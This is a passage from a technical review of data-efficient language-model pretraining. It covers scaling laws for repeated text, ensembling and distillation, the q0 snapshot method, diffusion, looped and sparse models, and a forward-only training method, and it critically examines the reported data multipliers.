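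The effect of model size is less settled. Qin and colleagues also found that models need more weight decay when data is repeated more, but this was clearest in small models. The best value for a model with 30 million parameters was 1.6. They compared models at equal numbers of tokens per parameter, so their smaller models were also trained on less text. That may explain the apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues, who trained every size on the same text.

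Vegesna and colleagues tested their rule on runs that used 16 times as much computation as the runs they had fitted it to. Its settings came within 0.01 nats of the best loss along every dimension they tried, while each older rule missed on at least one. On the data curve of Kim and colleagues, a difference of 0.01 at a loss of 3.43 corresponds to only about 3 percent more data. This is good evidence for the rule at moderate distances, but there is reason for caution over longer ones. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that settings carry over less reliably from small models to large ones when training uses weight decay and data grows with the model. It suggests that researchers do not yet understand how weight decay should scale in that case.

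### Disagreement over the formula

The test at 16 times the computation concerned the training settings. The choice of model size depends on the loss formula, for which researchers have proposed several candidates.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that, in its experiments, going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowered the loss more for large models than for small ones. Formulas that add a model term to a data term, as Chinchilla's does, can't capture this because they imply an equal reduction for both. The paper proposes SoftQ, a law with five constants in which model size and data interact throughout. SoftQ predicted held-out results better than the Chinchilla law and the effective-data approach, and also fitted the runs of Kim and colleagues best.

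This objection applies only partly to the law of Vegesna and colleagues, because its overfitting penalty contains both N and U, but the penalty can still grow without bound. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) avoids this with the form L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where L₀ is the loss of an uninformed guess and h combines the sources of error. The loss is close to E when h is small and never exceeds L₀, however large h becomes. Formulas with such different shapes can agree on small experiments but diverge widely when extrapolated to huge models.

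### Seven thousand times Chinchilla's size

Vegesna and colleagues extend theirs a very long way. For 5 trillion unique tokens, Chinchilla's ratio calls for 250 billion parameters. With a budget of 10^29 FLOPs, the new law calls for about 7,000 times as many, or more than 300 parameters per token and over 1.5 quadrillion in all. (A comparison with the number of synapses in the brain is part of their motivation.)

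Much of that factor comes from how the question is posed. One pass over 5 trillion tokens with a 250-billion-parameter model takes 7.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. The budget of 10^29 FLOPs is about 13,000 times larger, but the text stays the same, so the extra computation has to go into parameters, epochs or additional models. If fresh text were unlimited, following Chinchilla's ratio with the same budget would give a model with about 29 trillion parameters. The new prescription is about 60 times that size.

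The total also counts every member of an ensemble rather than a single network. Some members are probably snapshots of the same training run, which add parameters without requiring extra training compute. By the 6ND rule, training 1.75 quadrillion parameters in separate runs would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOPs per epoch, so the budget would cover fewer than two epochs, but Vegesna and colleagues say the models train for several.

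The evidence comes from a much smaller scale. The plotted weight-decay fits are for 50 million unique tokens, and 5 trillion is 100,000 times as many. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in a single exponent changes a prediction by a factor of about 3. The 1.4-billion-parameter model of Kim and colleagues took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, and 10^29 is more than 7 billion times that. The prescription suggests that the optimal size keeps growing with computation, but the figure of 7,000 deserves little weight.

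Even if the figure is right, it describes the best way to use a given budget, not how much a model would gain from it. Kim and colleagues' curve suggests that a single model would gain very little. On 200 million tokens, 300 parameters per token would mean a 60-billion-parameter model, 43 times their largest. Its predicted loss is lower by less than 0.04, which would raise the data multiplier only from 2.09 to about 2.29. Larger gains from the same text have to come from something other than the size of one model, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments they came from averaging several models.

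## Averaging many models trained on the same data

Training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling, lowers the loss further than enlarging a single model does. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, ensembling raised the data multiplier from about 2 to 3.75 for the models they trained, and to an estimated 5.17 in the limit. Every model in the ensemble has to run for each prediction, but a single small model can learn most of what the ensemble gained.

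### Why an average beats its members

Suppose two models predict a text of two tokens. The first gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Each model has a loss of 0.69 nats on one token and 2.30 on the other, a mean of 1.50. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.3 for both tokens, which lowers the mean loss to 1.20. The average does worse on each token than the better model, but it avoids the large loss from a very low probability. The negative logarithm rises more steeply as the probability approaches zero, so averaging probabilities never gives a higher loss than the mean of the models' losses. If both models had given each correct token the same probability, averaging would not have changed the loss.

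Kim and colleagues average the logits, which are the scores a model converts into probabilities. This is like taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one. If each model in the example puts all its remaining probability on a single wrong token, the correct tokens get 0.25 each and the loss is 1.39. The gain is smaller than before, but it still comes entirely from disagreement between the models.

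An ensemble's error also depends on how accurate its members are. The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' mean squared error minus their mean squared distance from that average, a rule *q0* cites from Krogh and Vedelsby (1995). If the true value is 6 and two models predict 3 and 7, their squared errors are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. Both predictions are 2 away from their average of 5, so the squared error of the average is 5 minus 4, or 1. An ensemble therefore improves if its members become more accurate, or if they disagree more at the same accuracy.

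Models trained on the same text make different predictions because their parameters start at random values and they are trained on the text in a random order. Kim and colleagues found that varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of averaging, with the order of the text helping slightly more. They explain the gain with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in which each of several features of the data is enough to predict most examples. A single model tends to learn only one of these features, while independently trained models learn different ones.

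Training the models independently seems to be essential. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, updating them through their combined prediction, the group beat a single model by only 0.02.

### What averaging can remove

*Scaling Theory for SlowRunning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separates two effects of training for many epochs. Each update uses a small batch of examples, and the random makeup of these batches adds variance within an epoch. Over many epochs the same examples repeat, so updates become correlated with earlier ones, which causes systematic overfitting.

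Yang and colleagues write the squared error of an ensemble of K models, in their simplified learning problem, as

error = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/K

C_self is the expected squared error of one model, and C_cross is the expected product of two different models' errors on the same example. The formula comes from multiplying out the square of the models' average error, where one in every K products pairs a model with itself. If C_self is 1.0 and C_cross is 0.6, the average of four models has an expected squared error of 0.7, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.6. The models share this remaining error partly because they learned from the same examples.

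Models in an ensemble should train for longer than a model used alone, because averaging reduces the part of the error that keeps growing during long training. How much longer depends on the problem. As the number of models, K, increases, the best training time grows in proportion to K in one case, grows as K^(2/3) in another, and levels off in a third. These results assume that the training data contains no errors.

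Language models behave similarly, though the effect on training time is weaker. Yang and colleagues trained 20 models on the same 20 million tokens and found that the part of the loss that averaging could remove shrank almost exactly as 1/K, where K is the number of models averaged. This part grew about tenfold between the early steps and epoch 40. In experiments with 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs grew as K^0.27, so each of four models should train for about 1.45 times as many epochs as a single model.

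An earlier theory paper, *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), argues by contrast that ensembling is a poor use of computation because enlarging the model helps more. This result and that of Yang and colleagues probably apply to different situations. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, training follows the usual one-pass rules while computation is scarce, and ensembling becomes attractive only once the model is large enough, relative to its data, to overfit.

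Their language-model experiments support ensembling in that second situation. An ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model with twice the width and the same total number of parameters. Across six model sizes, the advantage ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. However, all of these models were trained without weight decay, which large models need most, so the comparison probably overstates the ensembles' advantage.

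### Several small models or one large one

Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning weight decay for each model size. Their best single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57 on the 200-million-token corpus. As they averaged more such models, the loss fell toward 3.34, and the remaining gap shrank roughly inversely with the number of models. Enlarging a single model would lower the loss only to an estimated 3.43, and averaging just three models of 300 million parameters already gave a lower loss.

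Kim and colleagues found that models in an ensemble should usually be trained with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that work best for a single model. Each model then overfits more, and at 300 million parameters its own loss rises from 3.57 to 3.71. But the models also differ more from one another, and the loss that the ensemble approaches as more models are added falls from 3.34 to 3.27.

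The table applies the 1/K rule to these figures. The estimate for eight members with ensemble settings is close to the 3.32 that Kim and colleagues measured.

| Models averaged | Loss with single-model settings | Loss with ensemble settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| No limit | 3.34 | 3.27 |

Overfitted models help only when the ensemble has more than about three members. The members must also be reasonably large, because even an ensemble of unlimited models with 150 million parameters each would have a higher loss than the 3.43 limit for one large model.

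### Combining size and number

Kim and colleagues' best recipe increases both the size and the number of members. For each of four model sizes, they trained up to five members and estimated the loss with unlimited members. They then fitted a curve to these four estimates to predict the loss if model size were also unlimited. Their multiplier of 5.17 is based on the resulting estimate, a loss of 3.17.

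The 5.17 multiplier depends on one extrapolation built on another. The extrapolation in model size has some support, because the curve for single models predicted the loss of a new model with 3.2 billion parameters to within 0.008. For the number of members, a curve fitted to ensembles of up to four models was nearly the same as one fitted to ensembles of up to eight. Neither check covers the limit in which both model size and the number of members grow indefinitely. The baseline is more secure, since 5.17 times 200 million tokens is about 1 billion, which is within the range where Kim and colleagues measured the standard recipe.

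The largest ensemble they trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each, and its multiplier was 3.75. That is a better measure of what the method has achieved than 5.17, which is a forecast for an ensemble with more and larger members.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another model or an ensemble, the teacher. Kim and colleagues used eight models with 300 million parameters each as the teacher and a single model of that size as the student. They generated about 10 billion tokens of text from the teacher models without any prompt. They then trained the student on 33.4 billion tokens, with nine parts generated text to one part original corpus, which meant repeating the original corpus 16 times.

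The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the student's size. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement at one-eighth the size. Its loss was lower than the 3.43 estimated for an arbitrarily large single model. Training on text generated by the individual members produced a better student than training on text generated from their averaged predictions.

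More surprisingly, distillation also worked with a single teacher the same size as the student. The teacher had a loss of 3.71, and the student reached 3.43. The student needed the original text as well as the generated text. A student trained on the same number of tokens, all from generated text, ended at 4.07, much worse than its teacher.

### How a teacher can help without new data

A teacher trained on the same corpus as its student learns only from that corpus and from the random numbers used in training, so the student cannot get new facts from it. The student can improve only because ordinary training leaves some of the information in the corpus unused. There are several explanations of how a teacher makes that information easier to learn.

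A teacher model's probabilities carry more detail than the text itself. If a sentence ends with "sofa", the ordinary loss rewards the model only for predicting "sofa". A teacher might also give some probability to "chair" and "bench", so the student learns from one sentence that the three words can appear in similar places.

The teacher's confidence also changes how strongly the student learns each token. The correction to the correct token's logit is proportional to the target probability minus the student's probability. If the student gives the token a probability of 0.3 and the text alone sets a target of 1, the difference is 0.7. If 45 percent of the target instead comes from a teacher that gives the token 0.8, the target is 0.91 and the difference is 0.61. If the teacher gives it only 0.02, the target is 0.56 and the difference is 0.26. The student is therefore trained less strongly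 to memorize tokens to which the teacher gave a low probability, such as an unusual name. *q0* attributes both effects to an earlier analysis of "born-again networks", in which each new network learns from the previous one and often surpasses it.

Kim and colleagues favor another explanation, also from Allen-Zhu and Li. A new student starts from different random parameters, so it tends to learn different features than the teacher did when it trains on the original text. It also picks up the teacher's features from the generated text, and in effect becomes an ensemble of two models. This explanation fits the failure of the student that saw no original text. It fits less well when the student starts from the teacher's own parameters, as in q0. Neither paper tests the explanations against each other.

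### Results on test questions and mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tested their models on ARC-Easy (elementary science), PIQA (practical physical reasoning) and SciQ (science exams). The table gives the average accuracy on the three tests, with standard errors of about 0.7 points. Guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Model trained on 200 million tokens | Parameters in use | Average accuracy |
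|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | 300 million | 55.3% |
| Student of one teacher | 300 million | 60.5% |
| Best regularized single model | 1.4 billion | 60.7% |
| Student of eight teachers | 300 million | 62.2% |
| Five models of 300 million | 1.5 billion | 63.0% |
| Five models of 1.4 billion | 7 billion | 64.4% |

The largest ensemble scored 9 points higher than the best standard model. The student model with eight teachers scored 7 points higher, with no increase in size. Kim and colleagues later added four harder tests, and the ranking stayed much the same. All the models still scored close to chance on one of them, WinoGrande, so these tests provide little evidence about more difficult reasoning.

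A larger multiplier comes from continued training, in which an existing model trains further on specialized text. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a collection of mathematical text. They compared the results, averaged over three mathematics tests, with those of a model trained on all 73 billion.

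| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| Same text, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| Same text, smaller batches and four epochs | 35.8% |
| Two such models averaged | 38.8% |
| Four averaged | 40.4% |
| Eight averaged | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, one model | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues described this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency in the abstract of their paper's first version (September 2025). The version published at ICLR gives the figure only in an appendix, with the same scores.

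The experiment is sound, but 17.5 is a generous summary of it. About half of the improvement over the original settings came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which the 73-billion-token model did not use, although the researchers did tune its learning rate. They did not measure how its score grew with the amount of text, so a model trained on far fewer tokens might have scored nearly as well. Most of the ensemble's lead came from one test, GSM8K, where it scored 53.0 percent against 49.5. On the other two tests, it led by half a point or less.

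### How q0 builds a cheaper ensemble

Training every member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful because each one must relearn the basics of the language. In June 2026, Mandal and colleagues at Q Labs and Princeton published q0, a method that instead collects many members from a few long training runs, each divided into cycles of two epochs.

Within a cycle, the learning rate falls steadily to 8 percent of its peak, while weight decay rises from 70 to 100 percent of its peak. Early in the cycle, large steps and weaker decay let the model move among possible solutions. Toward the end, small steps and stronger decay help it converge on a good solution with small parameters.

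At the end of the cycle, the program saves a snapshot as a candidate for the ensemble. It then adds a little random noise to the parameters and raises the learning rate back to its peak, so the next cycle produces a somewhat different model. Older methods also collected snapshots from a cyclic run, but *q0* adds two steps that make the snapshots more useful.

The first addition is chain distillation. From the ninth cycle on, the previous snapshot serves as the teacher, and training minimizes

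L = (1 − α)·CE + α·T²·KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

CE is the ordinary loss on the actual next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from those of the previous snapshot, which acts as the teacher. The weight α is 0.45. The temperature T is 1.2, which slightly flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more, and the factor T² compensates for the weaker corrections that result. The teacher stays fixed during the cycle, and then the new snapshot replaces it as the teacher.

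Finally, q0 learns how much weight each snapshot should have. The researchers set aside about 132,000 tokens that no snapshot trained on and recorded the probability p that each snapshot i gave to each correct token t. They then chose weights w, which add up to one, to minimize the average of

−log(w₁p₁,ₜ + w₂p₂,ₜ + …)

Since the sum is inside the logarithm, a snapshot gets a high weight if it does well where the others do badly, even if its average loss is mediocre. To run a smaller ensemble, q0 keeps the snapshots with the largest weights and rescales their weights. An ensemble of eight snapshots chosen this way had a lower loss than a plain average of the eight individually best snapshots, and the two sets shared only two members.

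### What q0 gained

Mandal and colleagues tested the method with a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text. Two training runs of 64 cycles each gave 128 snapshots over 256 epochs in total. They compared the method with a strong baseline of eight independent models, trained for 32 epochs each and averaged with equal weights.

| Method | Models or snapshots | Total epochs | Validation loss |
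|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 8 | 256 | 3.0476 |
| q0 without distillation | 128 | 256 | 3.0283 |
| q0 | 128 | 256 | 3.0034 |
| q0, longer run | 480 | 960 | 2.9870 |

Distillation accounts for a little over half of the improvement over the baseline. It makes successive snapshots more alike, so averaging them helps less, but each snapshot improves by more than enough to make up for this. The improvement of 0.044 at 256 epochs is small but probably real, since repeated runs during development differed by only about 0.001. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.8 points on each of three question tests, though the standard errors are about 1 point.

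The longer run used five training runs and 3.75 times as many epochs, but lowered the loss by only another 0.016. The data multipliers, measured by loss against the nanochat reference curve, are 10.0 for the baseline, 12.0 for q0 and 12.9 for the longer run.

q0 also reached the baseline's loss sooner. It needed about 56 epochs instead of 256, or 67 if the final ensemble could have only eight members, as the baseline did. These are reductions of 4.6 and 3.8 times in epochs, but the saving in computation is smaller. The model has 30 layers, and q0 sends the text through ten of them five times, for a total of 70 layer passes per token. The baseline does this only in the second half of training, so it averages 50. The teacher adds another prediction for each token, at about a third of the cost of a normal training step. By this rough count, an epoch of q0 costs around 1.7 times as much as an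 epoch of the baseline, and the 4.6-fold saving becomes about 2.7-fold. (The researchers found that the extra layer passes would not have helped the baseline if it had used them throughout.)

With little computation, independent models are a bad choice. Mandal and colleagues compared several ways to use four epochs:

| Use of four epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Four models, one epoch each | 3.687 |
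| Two models, two epochs each | 3.501 |
| One model | 3.365 |
| One model, with four snapshots from the last epoch | 3.326 |

Dividing the epochs among models leaves each one undertrained, and averaging cannot offset that. Taking snapshots near the end of training lowers the loss and requires no extra training. For longer q0 schedules, a single training run was best up to about 128 epochs, and two were best from there to about 256. Beyond three runs, the differences were about 0.001.

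### The cost of running an ensemble

Averaging K models takes K times as much computation per predicted token as running one. Eight q0 snapshots take as much computation to run as a model with 14 billion parameters, and all 128 take as much as one with 230 billion. A developer who saves text this way might just be trading it for more computation each time someone uses the model.

A larger single model also takes more compute to run, so an ensemble should be compared with a single model that uses the same amount. On Kim and colleagues' corpus, an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models, 900 million parameters in total, beats the estimated limit for a single model of any size, so it makes better use of that compute. When each member has 150 million parameters, a large single model is the better choice.

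Distillation addresses the objection more directly. On Kim and colleagues' data curve, the student's loss of 3.36 corresponds to a multiplier of roughly 2.8, and the student has only 300 million parameters. Most of the added computation then happens during training, when computation is assumed to be plentiful. The student that learned from a single teacher reached a multiplier of about 2.3 without any ensemble.

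In continued training, an even simpler solution is to average the models' parameters. Kim and colleagues did this with their eight mathematics models, producing a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. It scored 41.3 percent, slightly better than the ensemble's 40.6 percent. This works because all eight started from the same trained model and stayed similar enough to combine. When the researchers averaged the parameters of models trained from scratch, the result did little better than guessing.

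The objection still holds for the best published results. Nobody has reported distilling the five-model ensemble whose multiplier is 3.75, and Mandal and colleagues leave distilling q0 to future work. The student that kept 83 percent of the gain learned from a weaker ensemble, and a small student may keep a smaller share of the gain from a stronger ensemble.

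## Other training objectives, architectures and update rules

The methods described so far all train a standard language model, which predicts the next token. Researchers have also changed what the model predicts, how its layers work and how training computes the updates. Diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens, at first seemed far more data-efficient than standard ones, but most of their lead disappeared when researchers trained both kinds with strong weight decay. Looped and sparse models make better use of repeated text in some experiments, though their clearest savings are in computation. Methods that replace backpropagation have not yet shown any gain in data efficiency.

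### How diffusion models learn from text

A diffusion language model learns by restoring missing tokens. For each training passage, the program takes these steps:

1. Draw a masking share r at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a blank marker with probability r.
3. Have the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.
4. Add up the losses on the hidden tokens and divide by r, so that lightly masked passages count as much as heavily masked ones.

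To generate text, the model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, usually beginning with the tokens it predicts with the highest probability.

Diffusion training masks different words in each epoch, so the same text provides a new prediction task each time. In the sentence "The storm closed the airport for two days", a standard model always has to predict "airport" from "The storm closed the", and after enough epochs it can memorize the answer. A diffusion model might have to restore "storm" and "two" in one epoch, and "closed", "airport" and "days" in the next. A passage of L tokens has 2^L possible masks but only L beginnings, so these eight words allow 256 prediction tasks instead of eight.

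This variety makes learning slower. Only about half the tokens are hidden on average, so each update has fewer predictions to learn from, and the model must learn to predict tokens in any order. According to an often-quoted estimate from 2024, a diffusion model needs 16 times as much training computation as a standard model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues lowered this to 12.8 with a more accurate measure of loss in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Hybrid models that write short blocks in order, and use diffusion only within each block, needed 3.0 to 7.8 times as much computation as a standard model.

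### When diffusion overtakes standard models

Two studies from 2025 tested whether diffusion is worth its extra computation when text is scarce. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 standard ones on 25 million, 50 million or 100 million unique tokens. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and trained for up to 800 epochs.

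The standard models were better at first but soon overfitted. On 100 million tokens, their lowest loss was 3.71, after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs. Fitting the effective-data formula gave an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for standard models, which means that repeated text remained useful to the diffusion models for far more epochs.

The computation at which diffusion caught up grew as U^2.174, where U is the number of unique tokens, so twice as much text requires 4.5 times the computation. On the fitted line, the crossover is at about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs for 100 million tokens and about 8 × 10^29 for 5 trillion. The latter is roughly eight times the budget that Vegesna and colleagues assumed for that amount of text. Such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that diffusion would become useful first on small, specialized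 corpora.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale, training each 1-billion-parameter model on 96 billion tokens, counting repeats. The number of unique tokens ranged from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. Diffusion overtook the standard model during training when there were up to 1.5 billion unique tokens, but had not done so by the end of the runs when there were more. Higher-quality text delayed the crossover. Larger models brought it forward, because larger standard models overfitted sooner.

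A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a standard model trained on 1.5 billion, which suggests a data multiplier of at least 3. In a longer run, a diffusion model trained for 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens scored 56 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, compared with 41 percent for a standard model. Diffusion also did better in a test with 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code, repeated about 150 times. However, the researchers estimate that diffusion needs over 100 times as much training computation as a standard model to reach its full potential.

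Ni and colleagues also found that a rising validation loss doesn't always mean worse answers. When a standard model overfitted, its loss rose on both the right and the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but it rose more on the wrong ones, so accuracy kept improving for a while. Comparisons by loss alone can therefore exaggerate the harm from repetition.

### The effect of a weak baseline

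Both studies used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which is far too low for standard models trained for many epochs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with both weak and strong weight decay. These are the validation losses:

| Model and weight decay | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, weak | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
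| Diffusion, weak | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Standard, strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With weak weight decay, diffusion models outperform standard models by 0.14 to 0.30. Strong weight decay improves both, and the standard models then do slightly better. At 257 million parameters, the standard model needed only 16 epochs, while the diffusion model was allowed up to 500.

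The last two rows are closer than they look, because the usual loss for a diffusion model is an upper bound. It averages over random orders of prediction, and the model does better in the order it uses to write. In the single-pass experiments of Wang and colleagues, the fitted curves for these two losses differ by about 0.05 at 10^20 FLOPs. A correction of that size would put diffusion slightly ahead of the standard model at 664 million parameters and about level with it at 257 million. The diffusion models also used weight decay tuned for standard models. Diffusion may therefore still have a small advantage in larger models, but the large early gap came mostly from poorly regularized baselines.

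A related objection is that a standard model could get the same benefit from noise in its input. The experiments disagree about this:

- Prabhudesai and colleagues hid some of the input tokens from a standard model, and separately dropped some of its attention signals. Neither lowered the loss. Training on 16 different token orders did help, and brought a standard model close to diffusion.
- Ni and colleagues found that masking 10 percent of the input helped a standard model, but left it well behind diffusion.
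- Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, drew a new masking share for each passage, as diffusion does, while still predicting the next token. With 600 million parameters and 3 billion unique tokens repeated 120 times, this model averaged 48.0 percent on six tests. The diffusion model averaged 48.1 and an unmasked standard model 46.8.

Varying the masking share may explain why masking worked better in the last experiment. Gao and colleagues also got higher scores from a standard model without masking. Raising weight decay to 0.5 gave an average score of 50.0 percent, and 10 percent dropout in the model's feed-forward layers gave 51.3 percent. They did not apply the same regularization to the diffusion model, so the result shows only that conventional regularization can replace the benefit of diffusion.

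Other kinds of noise work too. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Replacing 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.841. Replacing fewer tokens, while also training on some passages in reverse and sometimes predicting a token further ahead, lowered it to 3.805. But weight decay was only 0.033, so much of this gain might disappear against a well-tuned baseline. The masked-input regularization described earlier did improve on such a baseline.

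### Looped models

A looped model, like the one in q0, sends text through the same layers several times. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, divide the network into a prelude that processes the input, a core that repeats, and a coda that produces the prediction. Before each repeat, the model rescales the core's output and adds back the prelude's output to preserve information about the text.

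Looping a model's layers adds computation but no parameters in which to store individual passages. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses looping in a recipe for molecules, DNA and crystals. One of its models has 12 blocks of layers, and with three passes through the middle ten it performs 32 blocks' worth of computation. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite found that looped models reason about as well as ordinary models of the same computational depth but memorize much less.

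Chen and colleagues tested looping on scarce text by training models for ten epochs on 100 million tokens, with 1 to 12 loops. More loops reduced overfitting, and the best number of loops rose with the computation available. They also tuned the size and weight decay of a non-looped design, and looped models reached its best loss with 2.2 times less computation. The strong baseline makes this result convincing, but it is a saving in computation, not a data multiplier.

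*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) also shows how much the baseline matters. Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues trained models for ten passes over 100 million words and tested them on BLiMP, which measures whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

| Model | Parameters | Layer passes per token | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 97 million | 12 | 75.2% |
| 12 layers, looped four times | 97 million | 48 | 76.2% |
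| 24 layers | 180 million | 24 | 73.8% |
| 48 layers | 350 million | 48 | 70.8% |

The looped model beat the 48-layer model by 5.4 points with the same computation per prediction. But the 48-layer model had the lowest training loss and the worst accuracy, which suggests that it overfitted, and weight decay was only 0.1. At this setting, looping was a safer way to add computation than adding layers, but it beat the plain 12-layer model by only 1 point, which could be due to chance with three runs of each.

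Looping helps in some larger models. *Closing the Loop* (2026) converted an existing language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, into a looped one and reports that the looped version beat the original on most tests after both had trained further on the same data. However, *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) cites measurements in which an extra loop gave only part of the benefit of an extra block with its own parameters. Looping is therefore most attractive when parameters or data are scarcer than computation.

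### Recursive models trained on a thousand puzzles

Recursion has produced more striking results on puzzles. In 2025, the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples of each type of puzzle, without first training on text. It has a fast module that takes several steps for each step of a slow one. After each round of these steps, the model produces an answer, and the next round starts from the internal state left by the last. Training computes a loss after every round, so the model learns to improve on its earlier answers.

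HRM solved about 40 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test that asks for the rule behind a few pairs of colored grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 32 percent on puzzles it doesn't publish. It then examined the model part by part in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025):

- **Recursion between the modules** added little. An ordinary transformer of similar size, put in place of the two modules, came within about 5 points.
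- **Refinement over several rounds** mattered most. Training with it roughly doubled accuracy, from 19 to 39 percent.
- **Augmented examples** were essential. HRM trained on up to 1,000 rotated, mirrored and recolored versions of each puzzle, though about 300 were nearly as good.

The training set also included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the test answers. Most of the score came from learning those puzzles, and training on other puzzles helped much less.

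The figure of 1,000 examples therefore understates what the model received. The altered copies contain no new puzzles, but they teach the model what its designers already knew, that a rule usually still applies when a puzzle is rotated or its colors are changed. Few changes to ordinary text preserve its meaning as reliably.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) simplified the design further by replacing the two modules with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps the refinement and the augmentation. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Trained on 1,000 examples, it solved 87 percent of difficult Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55 percent for HRM. These results confirm that the two-speed hierarchy is unnecessary, but specialized puzzle solvers offer little evidence about learning from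 text.

A later model, HRM-Text, applies the approach to language. According to Chen and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens for about $1,500 and is competitive on reasoning tests with open models of 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. But its training data consisted of instructions paired with responses, some of them synthetic, instead of raw text, so it is hard to tell how much recursion contributed to the results.

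### Sparse training on repeated text

Sparse training holds a fixed share of the model's parameters at zero. In dynamic sparse training, the program regularly removes the smallest active parameters and activates others at random. The number of active parameters stays the same, but the updates spread over a larger network, which may slow memorization of repeated text.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Data Is Scarce*, using 500 training runs with 520 million to 2.6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. They fitted a version of the effective-data formula in which R*, the constant that sets how long repeated text stays useful, depends on sparsity. R* rose from 4.4 for dense models to 6.9 for models with half their parameters at zero. By the formula, 16 epochs on the same text are worth one epoch on 7.1 times as much unique text for the sparse models, compared with 5.3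 times for the dense ones, a gain of about a third.

The fitted law predicts the lowest loss at a sparsity of 45 to 50 percent. For 1.3 billion unique tokens, the best dense model under this law has 2.60 billion parameters. A model with about 60 percent sparsity is predicted to reach the same loss with 0.68 billion active parameters and about one-eighth of the training computation.

That eightfold saving counts only operations on active parameters, but current hardware and software often can't skip the zeros efficiently. If the computer processes the zeros too, each step takes 2.5 times as much computation (1/(1 − 0.6)), and the saving falls to about threefold. Wu and colleagues also project savings of 8 to 10 times for corpora of up to 130 billion tokens, 50 times the size of the largest corpus they used.

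Two weaknesses make the data-efficiency gain less certain. The formula can't represent a loss that rises as data is repeated, and neither could the 2023 version. The experiments also varied sparsity, model size, text and epochs but not weight decay, so stronger weight decay might give some of the same benefit as sparsity.

### Training without backpropagation

Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation. After each prediction, the program uses the chain rule of calculus to work backward through the layers and find how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Q Labs, the lab behind q0, argues that this method explores possible solutions poorly, which may be why networks need so much data.

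Its alternative, Dust, uses only forward passes. It adds random noise to the activations, the signals inside the network, and measures how the loss changes. If raising one signal by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02, the slope is about 0.2 and training should lower that signal. Dust perturbs many signals at once, so a single trial can't show which of them mattered. It therefore weights each random change by the resulting change in loss and averages over many trials to estimate the slopes. An ordinary optimizer then uses these estimates to update the parameters. Because the noise differs at every token, one forward pass tests thousands of perturbations.

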